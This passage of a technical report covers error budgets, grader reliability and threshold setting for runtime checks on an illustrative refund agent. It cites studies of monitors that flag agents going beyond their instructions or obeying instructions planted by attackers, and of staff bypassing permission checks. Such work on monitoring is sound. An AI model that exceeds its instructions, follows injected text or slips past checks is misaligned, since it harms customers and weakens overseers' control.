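The grader that saw every step looks much better, but 100 correct runs are too few to be sure. Finding no false failures among them is consistent with a true rate of up to 3.6%, which alone would exceed the error budget. About 1,000 correct runs without a false failure would bring that limit below 0.4%. This grader also did little to check the reply. When Mohammadi added one of four invented promises to the customer, the grader always caught one of the four but caught the other three in only one of 42 runs.

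Many studies report only how often a grader agrees with people, and the results vary widely. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), accuracy on 931 phone-agent runs ranged from 76% to 91%, depending on the method and the model. The verifier in *ANCHOR* (2026) agreed with people on 87 of 100 runs, with a 95% interval from 79% to 92%. In *iPrefBench* (2026), agreement on 100 runs was 97%.

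The shop can't set an error budget from 97% agreement alone, because if 3% of refunds are wrong, a grader that passes every refund is right 97% of the time and catches no errors. The shop needs to know *s* and *f* separately. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) comes closer by reporting how often a "success" verdict was correct. On web tasks, this was at most 70% of the time for every model grader it tested.

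Human graders also make mistakes. Two people who watched the same phone-agent run agreed 88% of the time on average. When Rosset and colleagues showed human graders the Universal Verifier's reasoning, the graders changed about 17% of their verdicts on whether the task had succeeded, nearly always from success to failure. Disagreement on that scale would make it hard to measure a 3% error rate. Refunds should be easier to grade if a written rule determines the correct amount, and two people could grade the doubtful cases.

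### When the grader changes

Updating the grader can change the reported error rate even when the agent has not changed. If an update made the refund grader fail 8% of correct refunds instead of 4%, the reported error rate would rise from 6.6% to 10.5%. The burn rate would then be 3.5, and the shop would get a ticket.

A newer grader may be stricter or more lenient than the one it replaces. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five version changes in models that graded essays, and all five changed how severely the models graded, in no consistent direction. In the table above, moving to GPT-5.2 made both WebVoyager and WebJudge stricter, so they passed fewer bad runs but failed more good ones.

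*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how successive versions of three models scored the same research proposals. The new Qwen was more lenient. The new Gemma seemed stricter on a specially constructed set, but the difference was unclear on the wider pool. The new Mistral gave 93% of the pool the same score, although it wrote a separate explanation for each proposal.

Zhang and Yang suggest running about 200 test gradings before switching versions. If the new grader gives almost everything the same score, the team should not use it. If it ranks the work in a different order, the team should regrade the old work. If only the overall level of the scores has shifted, the team can recalibrate. A pass-or-fail grader produces no ranking, so the shop would remeasure *s* and *f* instead.

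Some grader updates arrive without notice. To detect them, Li keeps a fixed set of human-graded items and has the current grader regrade them regularly. A change in the product can't affect these items, so if their grades shift, the grader must have changed. When alarms on the live work and on the fixed items occur close together, the method attributes them to a change in the grader.

Li tested this with text answers and summaries rather than agent runs. With 200 fixed items and one regrading for every five live items, the method correctly identified a stricter grading prompt in 110 of 120 runs on one dataset and in every run on the other. The number of regradings matters. In a test that simulated a change to the grader, with 50 fixed items and one regrading for every 20 live items, the method wrongly blamed the product in 48 of 60 runs because the alarm on the fixed items came too late.

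### Errors that arrive together, or late

The margins above also assume that errors are independent. A change to the model, its instructions or the refund policy breaks this assumption because it can cause many errors at once. If the refund agent's usual 750 monthly errors came in batches of ten, the total would typically vary by about 87 instead of 27. The agent would then exceed its budget of 900 in roughly one month in 25 by chance alone.

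Batches also make sampling less precise than the formula suggests, because tasks from the same day share the same model and policy. The shop can estimate a more realistic margin of error from how much the error rate varies between days. It should also record the model, instruction and policy versions with each task. If errors rise, it can then compare versions instead of waiting for the overall average to change.

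Errors discovered late make recent performance look better than it was. Suppose the shop finds half of its wrong refunds on the same day and the other half two weeks later, when customers check their bank statements. If the true error rate is a steady 3%, the measured rate is 1.5% for the latest 14 days and 2.3% for the whole 30-day window. The agent appears to have used 77% of its error budget when it has used all of it.

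The shop can correct for this if the delay is predictable. It assigns each error to the day the task finished, then divides the count for recent days by the share of errors it usually knows about by then. Here that share is half, so the 210 errors known from the latest 14 days become 420. Adding the 480 from the other 16 days gives 900. This correction fails for a new kind of error that nobody notices for the first two weeks, because scaling up a count of zero still gives zero. The shop should keep the month's result provisional until most late errors have had time to appear.

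### Tests that allow for constant checking

An ordinary 95% margin is meant for a single look at the data. A monitoring system looks again after every task, so a false alarm becomes more likely over time. Li repeated a standard statistical test at each new observation, with a 5% false-alarm rate per look, and got false alarms on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed. Sequential tests are designed for repeated looks.

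The oldest is Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test. It compares two possible error rates by asking how much better one explains the results than the other. For the refund agent, these could be the permitted 3% and a doubled rate of 6%. The ratio starts at 1, and each graded task changes it:

- a wrong refund multiplies it by 0.06 ÷ 0.03 = 2
- a correct refund multiplies it by 0.94 ÷ 0.97 ≈ 0.969

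After 20 correct refunds the ratio is 0.53, and one wrong refund then raises it to 1.07. The alarm fires at 100. If the true error rate is 3% or lower, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however often the shop checks. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) gives the general rule, which is to set the threshold at one divided by the acceptable chance of a false alarm. (Wald's full test also has a lower threshold for accepting the 3% rate and stopping, which continuous monitoring doesn't need.)

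This alarm would suit the agent with one task an hour. It would have at most a 1% chance of ever sending a needless page, instead of sending 22 a month, and it would still go off after seven failures in a row. But it would take about 400 tasks to detect a rise in the error rate to 6%, which is ten hours for the refund agent and 17 days for the smaller one. Changing the threshold can't make up for the smaller agent having so few tasks.

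The guarantee doesn't require independent errors. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) proves this for a similar test, provided that on every task the chance of a failure, given everything that came before, is no higher than the permitted rate. A bad policy document would break that condition while it was in use. The alarm might then fire even though the month as a whole stayed within budget, and the shop would probably want it to.

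Wald's test reacts slowly after a long good period. After 1,000 tasks at a 3% error rate, the ratio is typically below 0.0001, and detecting a rise to 6% would take about 1,200 tasks instead of 400. The cumulative sum method, which Page introduced in 1954, solves this by never letting the ratio fall below 1. It is called a sum because it normally adds logarithms instead of multiplying. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends this family of methods for monitoring language models after release.

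However, a cumulative sum will eventually give a false alarm. With a threshold of 100, an agent with an error rate of exactly 3% would trigger one roughly every 14,000 tasks, or every two weeks for the refund agent. Raising the threshold to 1,000 would extend this to about 20 weeks but delay detection of a 6% error rate by about 200 tasks. An alarm also means only that the error rate is probably too high, so the shop still needs the burn rate to decide how urgent the problem is.

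Confidence sequences are the equivalent for estimates. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains that they give a range for the error rate that stays valid under continuous checking. This range is wider than an ordinary one. Suppose the shop has graded 6,000 tasks and measured a 3.5% error rate. The ordinary 95% range is 3.0% to 4.0%, all of it just above the target. A confidence sequence tuned for that number of tasks gives about 2.8% to 4.2%, which includes the target, so a shop that has checked every day can't yet be confident that it has missed its objective.

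None of these tests corrects the grader's mistakes. With the grader that reports 6.6% when the true rate is 3%, a test for anything above 3% would soon raise an alarm about a healthy agent. The shop would have to test 6.6% against 9.2%, the rates this grader would report for true rates of 3% and 6%. Detecting a doubled error rate would then take about 1,000 tasks instead of 400.

Combining sequential tests with prediction-powered inference can recover some of that speed. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) found that adding a model's grades to a small number of human ones significantly shortened the time to an alarm when a question-answering model got worse. However, most prediction-powered methods for evaluating AI assume that earlier results don't influence which items people grade, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM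 Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026). A shop that sends more refunds for human review whenever the agent seems to be doing badly would break that assumption, so it would need one of the newer versions that don't rely on it.

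## How does an error budget set the strictness of runtime checks?

To stay within its error budget of 900 escaped errors, the refund agent needs a runtime check that stops at least 600 of its 1,500 wrong refunds. A check that blocked every refund would meet the budget, so the shop also needs a limit on false blocks. The two limits determine how strict the check should be. All figures for the refund agent are again illustrative.

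### Recording, blocking and alerting

When a check fires, the software can record the event, block the agent's action, alert a person, or do all three. The same threshold often controls all of these responses. Suppose the refund check gives each refund a suspicion score from 0 to 1, and at 0.7 it stops the payment and messages the engineer on call. If the engineer tires of the messages, they may raise the threshold to 0.9, and the check will then let through wrong refunds that it used to stop.

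Separate settings avoid this. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* lists three valid outputs of a monitoring system: alerts, tickets, and logs that nobody reads unless something else prompts them to. Most firings of a runtime check belong in the log, even if the check blocks the action.

Some products already allow this separation. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells a set of checks called Bedrock Guardrails, whose filters, when set to high strength, block even content rated harmful with low confidence. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces new capabilities to safely build generative AI applications* (2025) introduced a "detect mode". AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* says this mode reports what a filter found but takes no action, so a team can compare strengths without affecting customers. AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application*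 describes another interface that returns only a score from 0 to 1. The application's developers choose the threshold and whether to block, retry or ask a person.

Anthropic separates blocking from alerting in Claude Code, its programming agent. The company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a language model that reviews risky actions before they run. When it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. The system alerts the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

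When a check blocks an action, the result can still count towards an objective. Google applies error budgets to any indicator, so the shop can add an error budget for the share of correct refunds that the check lets through. Each block goes into the log, and a grader judges a random sample of the blocked refunds. The task counts as good if the refund was wrong and the agent then repaired it. Blocking a correct refund uses part of the separate budget for false blocks.

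Alerts fire only when the burn rate is high, so no single block triggers one. Suppose the check is allowed to block at most 2% of correct refunds and normally blocks 1%, but a faulty update makes it block 25%. The burn rate for false blocks rises to 12.5, and the six-hour page fires in just under three hours if the grades arrive promptly.

Microsoft's design for its agent package also uses policy violations as an input to a service-level objective. A team that does this should count blocked violations separately from those that got through, because only those that got through did any harm.

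### Two budgets

The shop limits escaped errors to the 900 that its 97% target allows, and false blocks to 570, which is 2% of the 28,500 correct results. It then compares the check's available settings, assuming that every error the check catches gets repaired.

| Setting | Wrong results caught | Correct results blocked | Escaped errors (limit 900) | False blocks (limit 570) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
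| Loose | 30% | 0.2% | 1,050 | 57 |
| Middle | 50% | 1% | 750 | 285 |
| Strict | 80% | 8% | 300 | 2,280 |

Only the middle setting meets both limits. The loose one lets through 150 errors too many, and the strict one blocks four times as many correct refunds as the shop allows.

The assumption about repairs matters because if the agent just tries again after a block, some of its second attempts will also be wrong and may pass the check. At the middle setting, the check catches 750 errors, and the budget has room for 150 more escapes. The shop therefore stays within its limit only if at least 80% of the caught errors end in a correct refund.

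A monitor's catch rate is hard to interpret without its false alarm rate. *StepShield* (2026) tested monitors that look for agents going beyond their instructions. In its test set, 8.1% of runs were bad. A monitor based on fixed patterns caught 86% of the bad runs but also flagged 78% of the good ones, so only 9% of its alerts were real. A language model caught 95.4% of the bad runs and flagged 5.6% of the good ones, so 60% of its alerts were real. The language model did far better, but it would still exceed the refund agent's 2% limit.

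### The price of the strict setting

The strict setting averages about 1.9 false blocks per error caught. As with the choice of target, though, the number of extra false blocks for each additional error caught matters more than the average.

| Change | Further errors avoided | Extra false blocks | False blocks per further error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check to loose | 450 | 57 | 0.1 |
| Loose to middle | 300 | 228 | 0.8 |
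| Middle to strict | 450 | 1,995 | 4.4 |

At the $20 loss per wrong refund assumed earlier, the strict setting is worth choosing over the middle one only if a false block costs less than about $4.50. If each false block takes $6 of staff time, moving from middle to strict would cost $11,970 and save $9,000.

How much harm a false block does depends mostly on what happens next. In Claude Code it usually causes one retry, because the agent finds another way. If the refund agent could resolve its false blocks for $2 each, the strict setting would cost an extra $3,990 and still save $9,000, so the 2% limit would be too tight. If a false block instead makes a customer wait three days for a refund, 2% may be too loose.

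Anthropic made a similar choice between two versions of its check. A quick first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding a slower second stage, which rechecks whatever the first one flags, cut false blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. If 10 in every 10,000 actions were dangerous (an invented figure), the second stage would remove about 810 false blocks and let through one more dangerous action. The 17% is uncertain because it comes from only 52 real cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

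The best setting also depends on how many errors the agent makes. If a better model halved the refund agent's errors to 750, the shop would meet its target without any check. It could then move to the loose setting, or remove the check if it cost more than it saved. If errors rose to 2,400, the middle setting would let 1,200 of them through, and the strict one would block about 2,200 correct refunds. No setting would meet both limits, so the shop would have to improve the agent or the check, or have people review more refunds.

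### Checks that run at every step

If an error budget limits the share of tasks with a false block, the share of steps falsely blocked must be much lower. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that a check with a 5% false-alarm rate at each step raises at least one false alarm in 40% of good 10-step tasks and 64% of good 20-step tasks, if the false alarms are independent. To keep false blocks below 2% of 20-step tasks, the refund agent's check could block only about 0.1% of correct steps.

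Even Claude Code's false-block rate of 0.4% per action would affect 7.7% of tasks with 20 checked actions. A team should therefore measure false blocks in the same unit as its limit. If it measures them per step but sets the limit per task, its check may be many times too strict.

### The Neyman–Pearson trade-off

The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson formalised this kind of choice in 1933. Their approach sets a limit on one type of error and then makes the other as rare as possible. For the refund check, with *t* as the threshold, that means:

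maximise the share of wrong refunds caught at *t*, while the share of correct refunds blocked at *t* is at most 2%

They also proved that the best rule blocks cases in order of likelihood ratio, highest first. This ratio is how much more common the evidence is among wrong refunds than among correct ones. Suppose 20% of wrong refunds and 0.5% of correct ones exceed the price of the order, a ratio of 40. Another 30% of wrong refunds and 6% of correct ones are for orders over a year old, a ratio of 5, and no refund has both signs.

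Blocking every refund in the first group uses 0.5 points of the 2% limit. The remaining 1.5 points allow the check to block a quarter of the old orders, so it catches 20% + 7.5% = 27.5% of wrong refunds. If it started with the old orders instead, it would reach the limit after blocking a third of them and catch only 10% of wrong refunds.

*DualMem* (2026) uses the criterion in software that detects objects in images, to set a threshold that would otherwise be "a magic number". It stayed within its limit with two of the three detectors reported and exceeded it with the third, because the data used to set the threshold can differ from the data the system later processes.

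Neyman and Pearson's method controls only one of the two rates. It finds the highest catch rate possible under a 2% limit, but more than 900 errors may still escape. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) controls both rates by allowing a third answer, "undecided". The best rule of this kind decides the cases with the highest and lowest scores and leaves those in the middle undecided.

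For the refund agent, the check could block every refund that the loose setting flags and send a person those that only the strict setting flags. If the strict setting flags everything that the loose one does, the person would review 750 wrong refunds and 2,223 correct ones in the window, or about 99 refunds a day. If the reviewer made no mistakes, escaped errors would fall to 300, and the check would block only 57 correct refunds.

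Real reviewers may do much worse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used the programming agent and saw one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary approval requests. They refused it 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own projects. But if refund reviewers caught only 13.6% of the wrong refunds they saw, 948 errors would get through and the shop would miss its target.

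### Conformal risk control

Real checks often have many possible thresholds instead of three. Conformal risk control chooses one from labelled examples, so that the expected loss on the next case stays below a chosen level. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced it in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022). Let *n* be the number of labelled tasks, *B* the largest possible loss on one task, and α the chosen level. The method picks the loosest threshold for which:

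(total loss on the labelled tasks + *B*) ÷ (*n* + 1) ≤ α

For the refund agent, the loss is 1 if a wrong refund passes the check and 0 otherwise, and α is 0.03. With 2,000 labelled tasks, the rule is (wrong refunds passed + 1) ÷ 2,001 ≤ 0.03, so the check can pass at most 59 wrong refunds. The shop runs the check on those tasks at each threshold and chooses the loosest threshold that stays within this limit.

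The extra 1 counts the next task, whose result is not yet known, as a failure. If the next task comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to be any of the 2,001. At most 60 of those are escaped errors, so the chance that the next task is one is at most 3%. With fewer than 33 labelled tasks, the extra 1 alone would exceed the limit, and the method would use the strictest threshold.

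The guarantee holds on average over the sets of labelled tasks the shop might have drawn. The threshold from one particular set can have a true rate above 3%, and with 2,000 tasks it could be as high as about 3.7%. The method also uses nearly the whole error budget, which would leave the refund agent almost no room for a bad day. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, with a continuous score, the expected loss is at least α − 2*B* ÷ (*n* + 1), which is 2.9% here. To keep 150 errors spare, the shop should set α to 2.5%, which allows 49 escaped errors among the 2,000 tasks.

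The same idea can limit false blocks. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, use only examples known to be harmless. For each new item they calculate:

*p* = (1 + number of harmless examples with at least as high a score) ÷ (*n* + 1)

Blocking an item only when *p* is at most 0.02 keeps the expected rate of false blocks at or below 2%. With 2,000 correct refunds as examples, the check would block a new refund only if 39 or fewer of them scored at least as high.

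The limit on escaped errors sets the loosest acceptable threshold, and the limit on false blocks sets the strictest. Any threshold between them meets both limits. If the first threshold is stricter than the second, no threshold for this check can meet both limits.

Bista and colleagues also use *p* to choose the response. Their system clears an item if *p* is above 0.10, sends it to an analyst between 0.01 and 0.10, sends it to a specialist between 0.005 and 0.01, and blocks it automatically at 0.005 or below. Of the refund agent's 28,500 correct results, the expected number not cleared would be at most 2,850, including at most about 142 blocked automatically.

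The test used nearly 8,000 emails, with a 1% limit on false alarms. It compared the method with an ordinary threshold chosen to meet the same limit on a separate set of emails.

| Model | Caught, ordinary threshold | False alarms | Caught, conformal threshold | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained for the task | 99.6% | 0.8% | 99.5% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.8% | 4.0% | 87.5% | 0.8% |
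| GPT-4o | 88.7% | 1.5% | 56.4% | 0.1% |

Of the two general-purpose models, Claude Sonnet 4 gave only 11 different scores and GPT-4o only 10, so a slightly stricter threshold could greatly increase the number of emails flagged. Averaging three varied runs of GPT-4o gave 105 different scores, and the check then caught 73% of bad emails with 0.5% false alarms. Both models are old, and about 71% of the bad emails were spam rather than phishing, so these catch rates are weak evidence about current models. Any check that asks a model for a round number will also have coarse scores.

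*Taming Variability* (2025) used conformal risk control to set the threshold for a model that judges other models' answers. The shop could do the same with its own grader, if the grader is fast enough to run before the payment.

### Where the guarantee fails

Conformal risk control assumes that the labelled tasks and the live ones are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A new model, a changed instruction or a new refund policy breaks this assumption. When Bista and colleagues set a threshold on one collection of harmless emails and applied it to another, the false-alarm rate reached 2.1% instead of 1%. They recommend finalizing the whole check before calibrating it on fresh examples, and repeating this after any change to the model or its instructions. They also advise using at least 1,000 harmless examples, because the result varied widely between samples of 100.

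Gao found a larger gap with agents. The monitors predict whether an agent will obey an instruction planted by an attacker, using the model's internal activity, the visible record of the run, or both. Thresholds meant to give at most 10% false alarms gave 18.7% to 20% on new tasks. Another monitor ranked runs well, scoring 0.92 where chance is 0.5, but at the threshold for 5% false alarms it caught none of the 38 unsafe cases. Gao requires 95% confidence in each limit rather than an average guarantee, which takes at least 59 independent safe cases for a 5% limit. One benchmark had only 23, so the method set no threshold. By the same formula, the refund agent's 2% limit would need at least 149 correct refunds.

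The method also requires that a stricter threshold never increases the loss. The number of escaped errors among all tasks normally meets this condition, but the error rate among released results does not. If the check releases ten refunds and one is wrong, the error rate is 10%. If a stricter threshold then blocks one of the correct refunds, the rate rises to 11%. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) identifies this problem in systems that withhold doubtful answers, and Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that their method can miss its limit by almost any amount in such cases. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the guarantee to these cases if the procedure for choosing the threshold is stable, meaning that one more example would hardly change the threshold.

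An agent that retries after a block can also violate the condition. Suppose 5% of false blocks lead the refund agent to replace a correct refund with a wrong one that passes the check. The strict setting would then cause 114 new errors. The shop should therefore count the final result of each task, after any retries.

An overall limit, like a weighted budget, can hide a dangerous kind of error. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) examines individual fields in an agent's tool calls, such as the text of an email and the address it goes to. Fields that set a recipient or a payment account made up about 12% of all fields. A 1% limit across all fields would allow an error rate of about 8% in these fields if all the errors fell there. In one test, only 2.9% of all fields were both wrong and allowed, but the check let through every recipient or account that an attacker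 had altered.

The study's solution is a separate threshold for each type of field. With a 1% error limit on recipients and accounts, this kept error rates in those fields between 0% and 0.3% across six models. It also reduced the useful work agents could do to between 9% and 15% on the study's measure. Single-threshold methods reached up to 43%, but broke the limit on at least one model. These results used a score with access to the attacker's text, which a live check wouldn't have. Rare fields are also hard to certify, because the lowest error limit the method can guarantee from *n* examples is 1 ÷ (*n* + 1), or 4.3% for 22 examples.

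Some targets are out of reach for any threshold. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the smallest share of results that a system must withhold when its error rate *e* is above the permitted rate α:

minimum share withheld = (*e* − α) ÷ (1 − α)

For the refund agent this is 0.02 ÷ 0.97, or 2.1%. Even a perfect check would have to withhold about 619 refunds, rather than the 600 calculated earlier, because withheld refunds no longer count towards the total. If the shop corrects the withheld refunds and sends them out, 600 is enough. Imperfect checks have to withhold more. Kotte tried 716 combinations of models, datasets, confidence scores and targets, with permitted error rates of up to 20%. The best method could guarantee the target in only 80 of them.

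Kotte also applied thresholds set on one dataset to another, and they missed the target in 14 of 16 cases. The test was severe, since the models were wrong at least 40% of the time on the new data and the target was 10%. A method that kept adjusting the threshold did no better, because it received feedback only on the answers it released. Kotte proves that no method with this limitation can guarantee the target under every possible change and still release anything. A monitor that was also given the correct results for withheld answers never missed the target. The shop should therefore grade some of the refunds it blocks as well as those it pays.

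### Replaying recorded tasks

A team can choose a sensible threshold without conformal methods. It can have people grade a random sample of recorded tasks, run the check on those tasks at several thresholds, and count the escaped errors and false blocks at each one.

Suppose it replays 2,000 tasks, 100 of which ended in wrong refunds. At the middle setting, the check catches 50 of them, a catch rate of 50% with a 95% margin of error of about ±10 percentage points. If the agent's 5% error rate is accurate, roughly 600 to 900 errors would escape each month, so this setting probably meets the limit. The loose setting catches 30, so about 915 to 1,185 errors would escape, which probably exceeds the limit. A sample of 200 tasks would contain only about ten wrong refunds, too few to tell the settings apart.

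The sample has to include refunds that the existing check blocked. If it includes only refunds that went out, it will miss the errors the check stopped, and a looser threshold will look safer than it is. The shop should also choose the threshold using one half of the sample and confirm it on the other, because the threshold that looks best on one set of refunds usually does so partly by luck.

A replay shows what the check would have blocked, but not what the agent would have done next. Before relying on a new threshold, the shop can test it on live tasks without blocking anything, as in AWS's detect mode, and then enforce it on a small share of them.

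The shop should record each choice of threshold, as it does the objective. An entry for the refund agent might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Check and threshold | Refund amount check, version 4, blocks at 0.71 |
| Limits | 900 escaped errors and 2% false blocks in 30 days |
| Evidence | 2,000 graded tasks from May: caught 50 of 100 wrong refunds, blocked 19 of 1,900 correct ones |
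| Reason | The looser setting missed the limit on escapes, and the stricter one missed the limit on false blocks |
| Agent at the time | Versions of the model, instructions, tools and refund policy |
| Approved by | Head of customer service and lead engineer |
| Next review | 1 September, or any change to the agent or the check |

If the error budget policy allows a temporary tightening when the budget runs low, that change needs its own entry and an end date.

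### Bypassed checks

A strict check does little if people turn it off. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission requests. About 62% of users had either turned off the requests or told the agent not to ask again about a whole class of commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests turned off.

Suppose staff at the shop can skip the refund check when they are busy, and do so on a quarter of tasks. The middle setting would then catch about 562 errors instead of 750, and 938 would escape. The shop would miss its target even though the check worked as designed. To meet the target, staff can skip the check on at most 20% of tasks, and only if those tasks are no riskier than the rest.

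The log should therefore record every bypass, including who approved it, which check it affected, how long it lasted and how many tasks went through. The shop should also grade a sample of those tasks. If their error rate is no higher than that of checked tasks, the check may be unnecessary for that kind of refund. If many people bypass the same check, it may be producing too many false blocks. The shop can then use the replay to see whether a looser setting would still meet the limit on escapes.

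### Does this only move the arbitrary choice?

A sceptic could object that the shop has replaced an arbitrary threshold with arbitrary targets, because someone still had to choose the 97% and the 2% for false blocks.

The objection is partly right, since no formula can decide how many wrong refunds are acceptable. But people can debate a target more easily than a threshold. A manager can judge 900 wrong refunds by their cost and the number of complaints, whereas few people could say whether 0.71 is a better threshold than 0.65. The target also keeps its meaning when the check is updated, while a threshold of 0.71 might then catch twice as many errors or half as many.

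The choice of setting may not depend much on the exact target, either. In the example, the middle setting is the only one that qualifies for any limit on escapes from 750 to 1,049 (targets from about 96.5% to 97.5%) and any limit on false blocks from 1% to just under 8%. People who disagree about the target within those ranges would still choose the same setting. With a continuous score, a small disagreement about the target would shift the threshold a little, but it would usually change the number of refunds the check stops only slightly.

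The objection is stronger when a team sets a target and then ignores it. Google warns that an objective is just another performance figure unless the organisation commits to using the error budget for decisions and has a process for refining the target. If the shop would keep the check at 0.71 regardless of the replay results, the 97% target has no effect on the check.

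## What should happen when the budget runs low or out?

Google wants the product manager, the developers and the reliability team to approve the error budget policy in advance, and treats their approval as a test of whether the objective is suitable. For example, developers who won't accept a freeze on new features when the service misses a 99.9% objective can argue for a lower one.

### Google's example policy

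*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) sets out rules for an invented mobile game. If the game has exceeded its error budget over the past four weeks, the team halts all changes and releases, except fixes for security problems and highest-priority bugs, until the game is back within its objective. The policy is not meant as a punishment. Disputes go to the chief technology officer.

The freeze applies whatever caused the overspend, but whether the team must work on reliability depends on the cause. It must if its own bug or procedure was responsible. It may keep building features if the cause was a company-wide network problem, or a service run by another team that has frozen its own releases.

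Measurement mistakes also affect whether the team must work on reliability. It must do so if the error count missed errors that would have broken the objective, but not if the count included errors that affected nobody. An agent's grader can make either mistake, so the team should check a sample of its grades before acting on an empty budget.

A single incident that uses more than 20% of the four-week budget also requires a postmortem, a written analysis of what went wrong, with at least one top-priority repair. For the illustrative refund agent, 20% is 180 errors. The day with the outdated refund policy had 175 more errors than usual, so it would fall just short of the threshold.

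### How long a freeze lasts

That bad day put the agent 25 errors over its budget, and it will stay over budget until the day drops out of the window. Under Thurgood's rule, the shop would freeze all changes for about a month because of a fault it had corrected within a day.

Hilton, Warner and Bramley (2018), in *Good housekeeping for error budgets*, accept that a month-long freeze may be impractical and call freezing a last resort. A team could instead raise the time it spends on reliability from 5% to 50%, or appoint one person to find the causes, provided the company has promised to act on the findings. They also warn that changes pile up during a freeze and cause a burst of failures when it ends. The shop should therefore release its agent's waiting changes one at a time, so it can tell whether a new model, tool or instruction caused the next rise in errors.

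Tipton and Bramley (2018), in *Applying the Escalation Policy*, work through a more lenient policy. In one scenario, another team's bad release makes half of a service's requests fail for an hour. This uses about 70% of the 30-day budget, and background errors use the rest. The team doesn't impose a freeze, because it knows the cause and judges it unlikely to recur. A freeze begins only if the 30-day budget is gone and the cause is still unknown. If the 90-day budget runs out too, the engineers ask senior executives for more staff. This policy suits the refund agent better, since a freeze can't protect customers from a fault that no longer exists.

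Hilton and colleagues also describe giving product managers a small number of "silver bullets", each of which lets them release a critical feature during a freeze. Each use counts as a failure and requires a postmortem. The shop would also need exceptions for the change that repairs the fault and for updates to the refund policy. Without the second exception, the agent would keep applying the old policy.

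### What an agent's operator can do

A freeze prevents new faults but doesn't fix existing ones. Suppose a change to the refund agent's instructions raises escaped errors from 25 to 40 a day, with the runtime check at its middle setting. The table compares the possible responses. In this example, a person takes two minutes to review a refund, catches 75% of the wrong ones, and takes five minutes to handle a refund from scratch. All the figures are invented.

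| Response | Agent's wrong refunds per day | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze changes to instructions, tools and model | 40 | Delays improvements |
| Roll back the faulty change | 25 | Loses whatever the change improved |
| Move the check to its strict setting | 16 | 64 more false blocks a day |
| Have people review every refund | 10 | 33 staff hours a day |
| Limit the agent to refunds under $50 (70% of them) | 28 | 25 staff hours a day |
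| Stop the agent | 0 | 83 staff hours a day |

Rolling back is the obvious choice if the shop's own change caused the problem and the old version still works. The strict setting, normally too expensive, is now worth using. It stops 24 more errors a day, which saves $480 at $20 each, while 64 false blocks at $6 each cost about $385. But it exceeds the 2% limit on false blocks, so the error budget policy has to allow the exception and specify when it ends.

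Limiting the agent to small refunds reduces the size of its errors more than their number. The shop can also restrict the agent by type of task. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) proposes a design for agents that repair computer networks, in which the agents lose autonomy only for the category of incident where failures have passed a threshold. If failures rise across all categories, the whole system switches to only giving advice. Similarly, if only refunds for damaged goods were going wrong, the refund agent could keep handling refunds for late deliveries.

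Microsoft lists four actions for when an error budget runs out. None of them adds human review or narrows the agent's permissions, and one, slowing the agent down, doesn't change its error rate.

### Autonomy that depends on the budget

*The CASE Framework* would adjust an agent's autonomy continuously. It takes the usual error budget, *B* = (1 − SLO) × *N* decisions, and makes autonomy *a* at time *t* depend on what remains:

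*a*(*t*) = *g*(*B* remaining at *t*), where *g* is non-decreasing

"Non-decreasing" means that a larger remaining budget never gives the agent less autonomy. The agent's scope widens while the budget is healthy, then shrinks as the budget runs down and human review increases. Once the budget is gone, the scope can't expand at all.

This leaves most of the decision to whoever chooses *g*. A constant function is non-decreasing, so the formula would allow an agent's autonomy to never change. A more natural choice, such as restricting any agent with less than 20% of its budget left, would restrict the refund agent permanently, just as a warning at that level would never stop. If the budget reset on the first of each month, the agent would lose its autonomy around day 29 of every normal month and regain it two days later. Burn rate is a better basis because it stays at 0.83 throughout.

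None of the framework's three studies tests the rule, so whether it reduces errors is unknown. The first study classifies 62 documented agent failures, the second examines the features of 22 software tools, and the third scores 35 companies' deployments from public descriptions. Budget-controlled autonomy is expected only at the highest of the framework's five maturity levels, and all 35 deployments scored at the lowest.

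Bhati (2026), in *Beyond Code Generation*, proposes an "autonomy budget" for programming agents that also covers money and human attention. The operator chooses the plan with the highest value of:

*V* − *λC* − *μL* − *νH*

*V* is the expected value of work that passes every required check, *C* is its cost, *L* is the expected loss from failures, and *H* is the human attention it needs. The organisation sets the weights *λ*, *μ* and *ν*. Security rules and service-level objectives remain fixed limits, so a plan that breaks them is ruled out even if its cost is low. Bhati presents this as a proposal that still needs validation.

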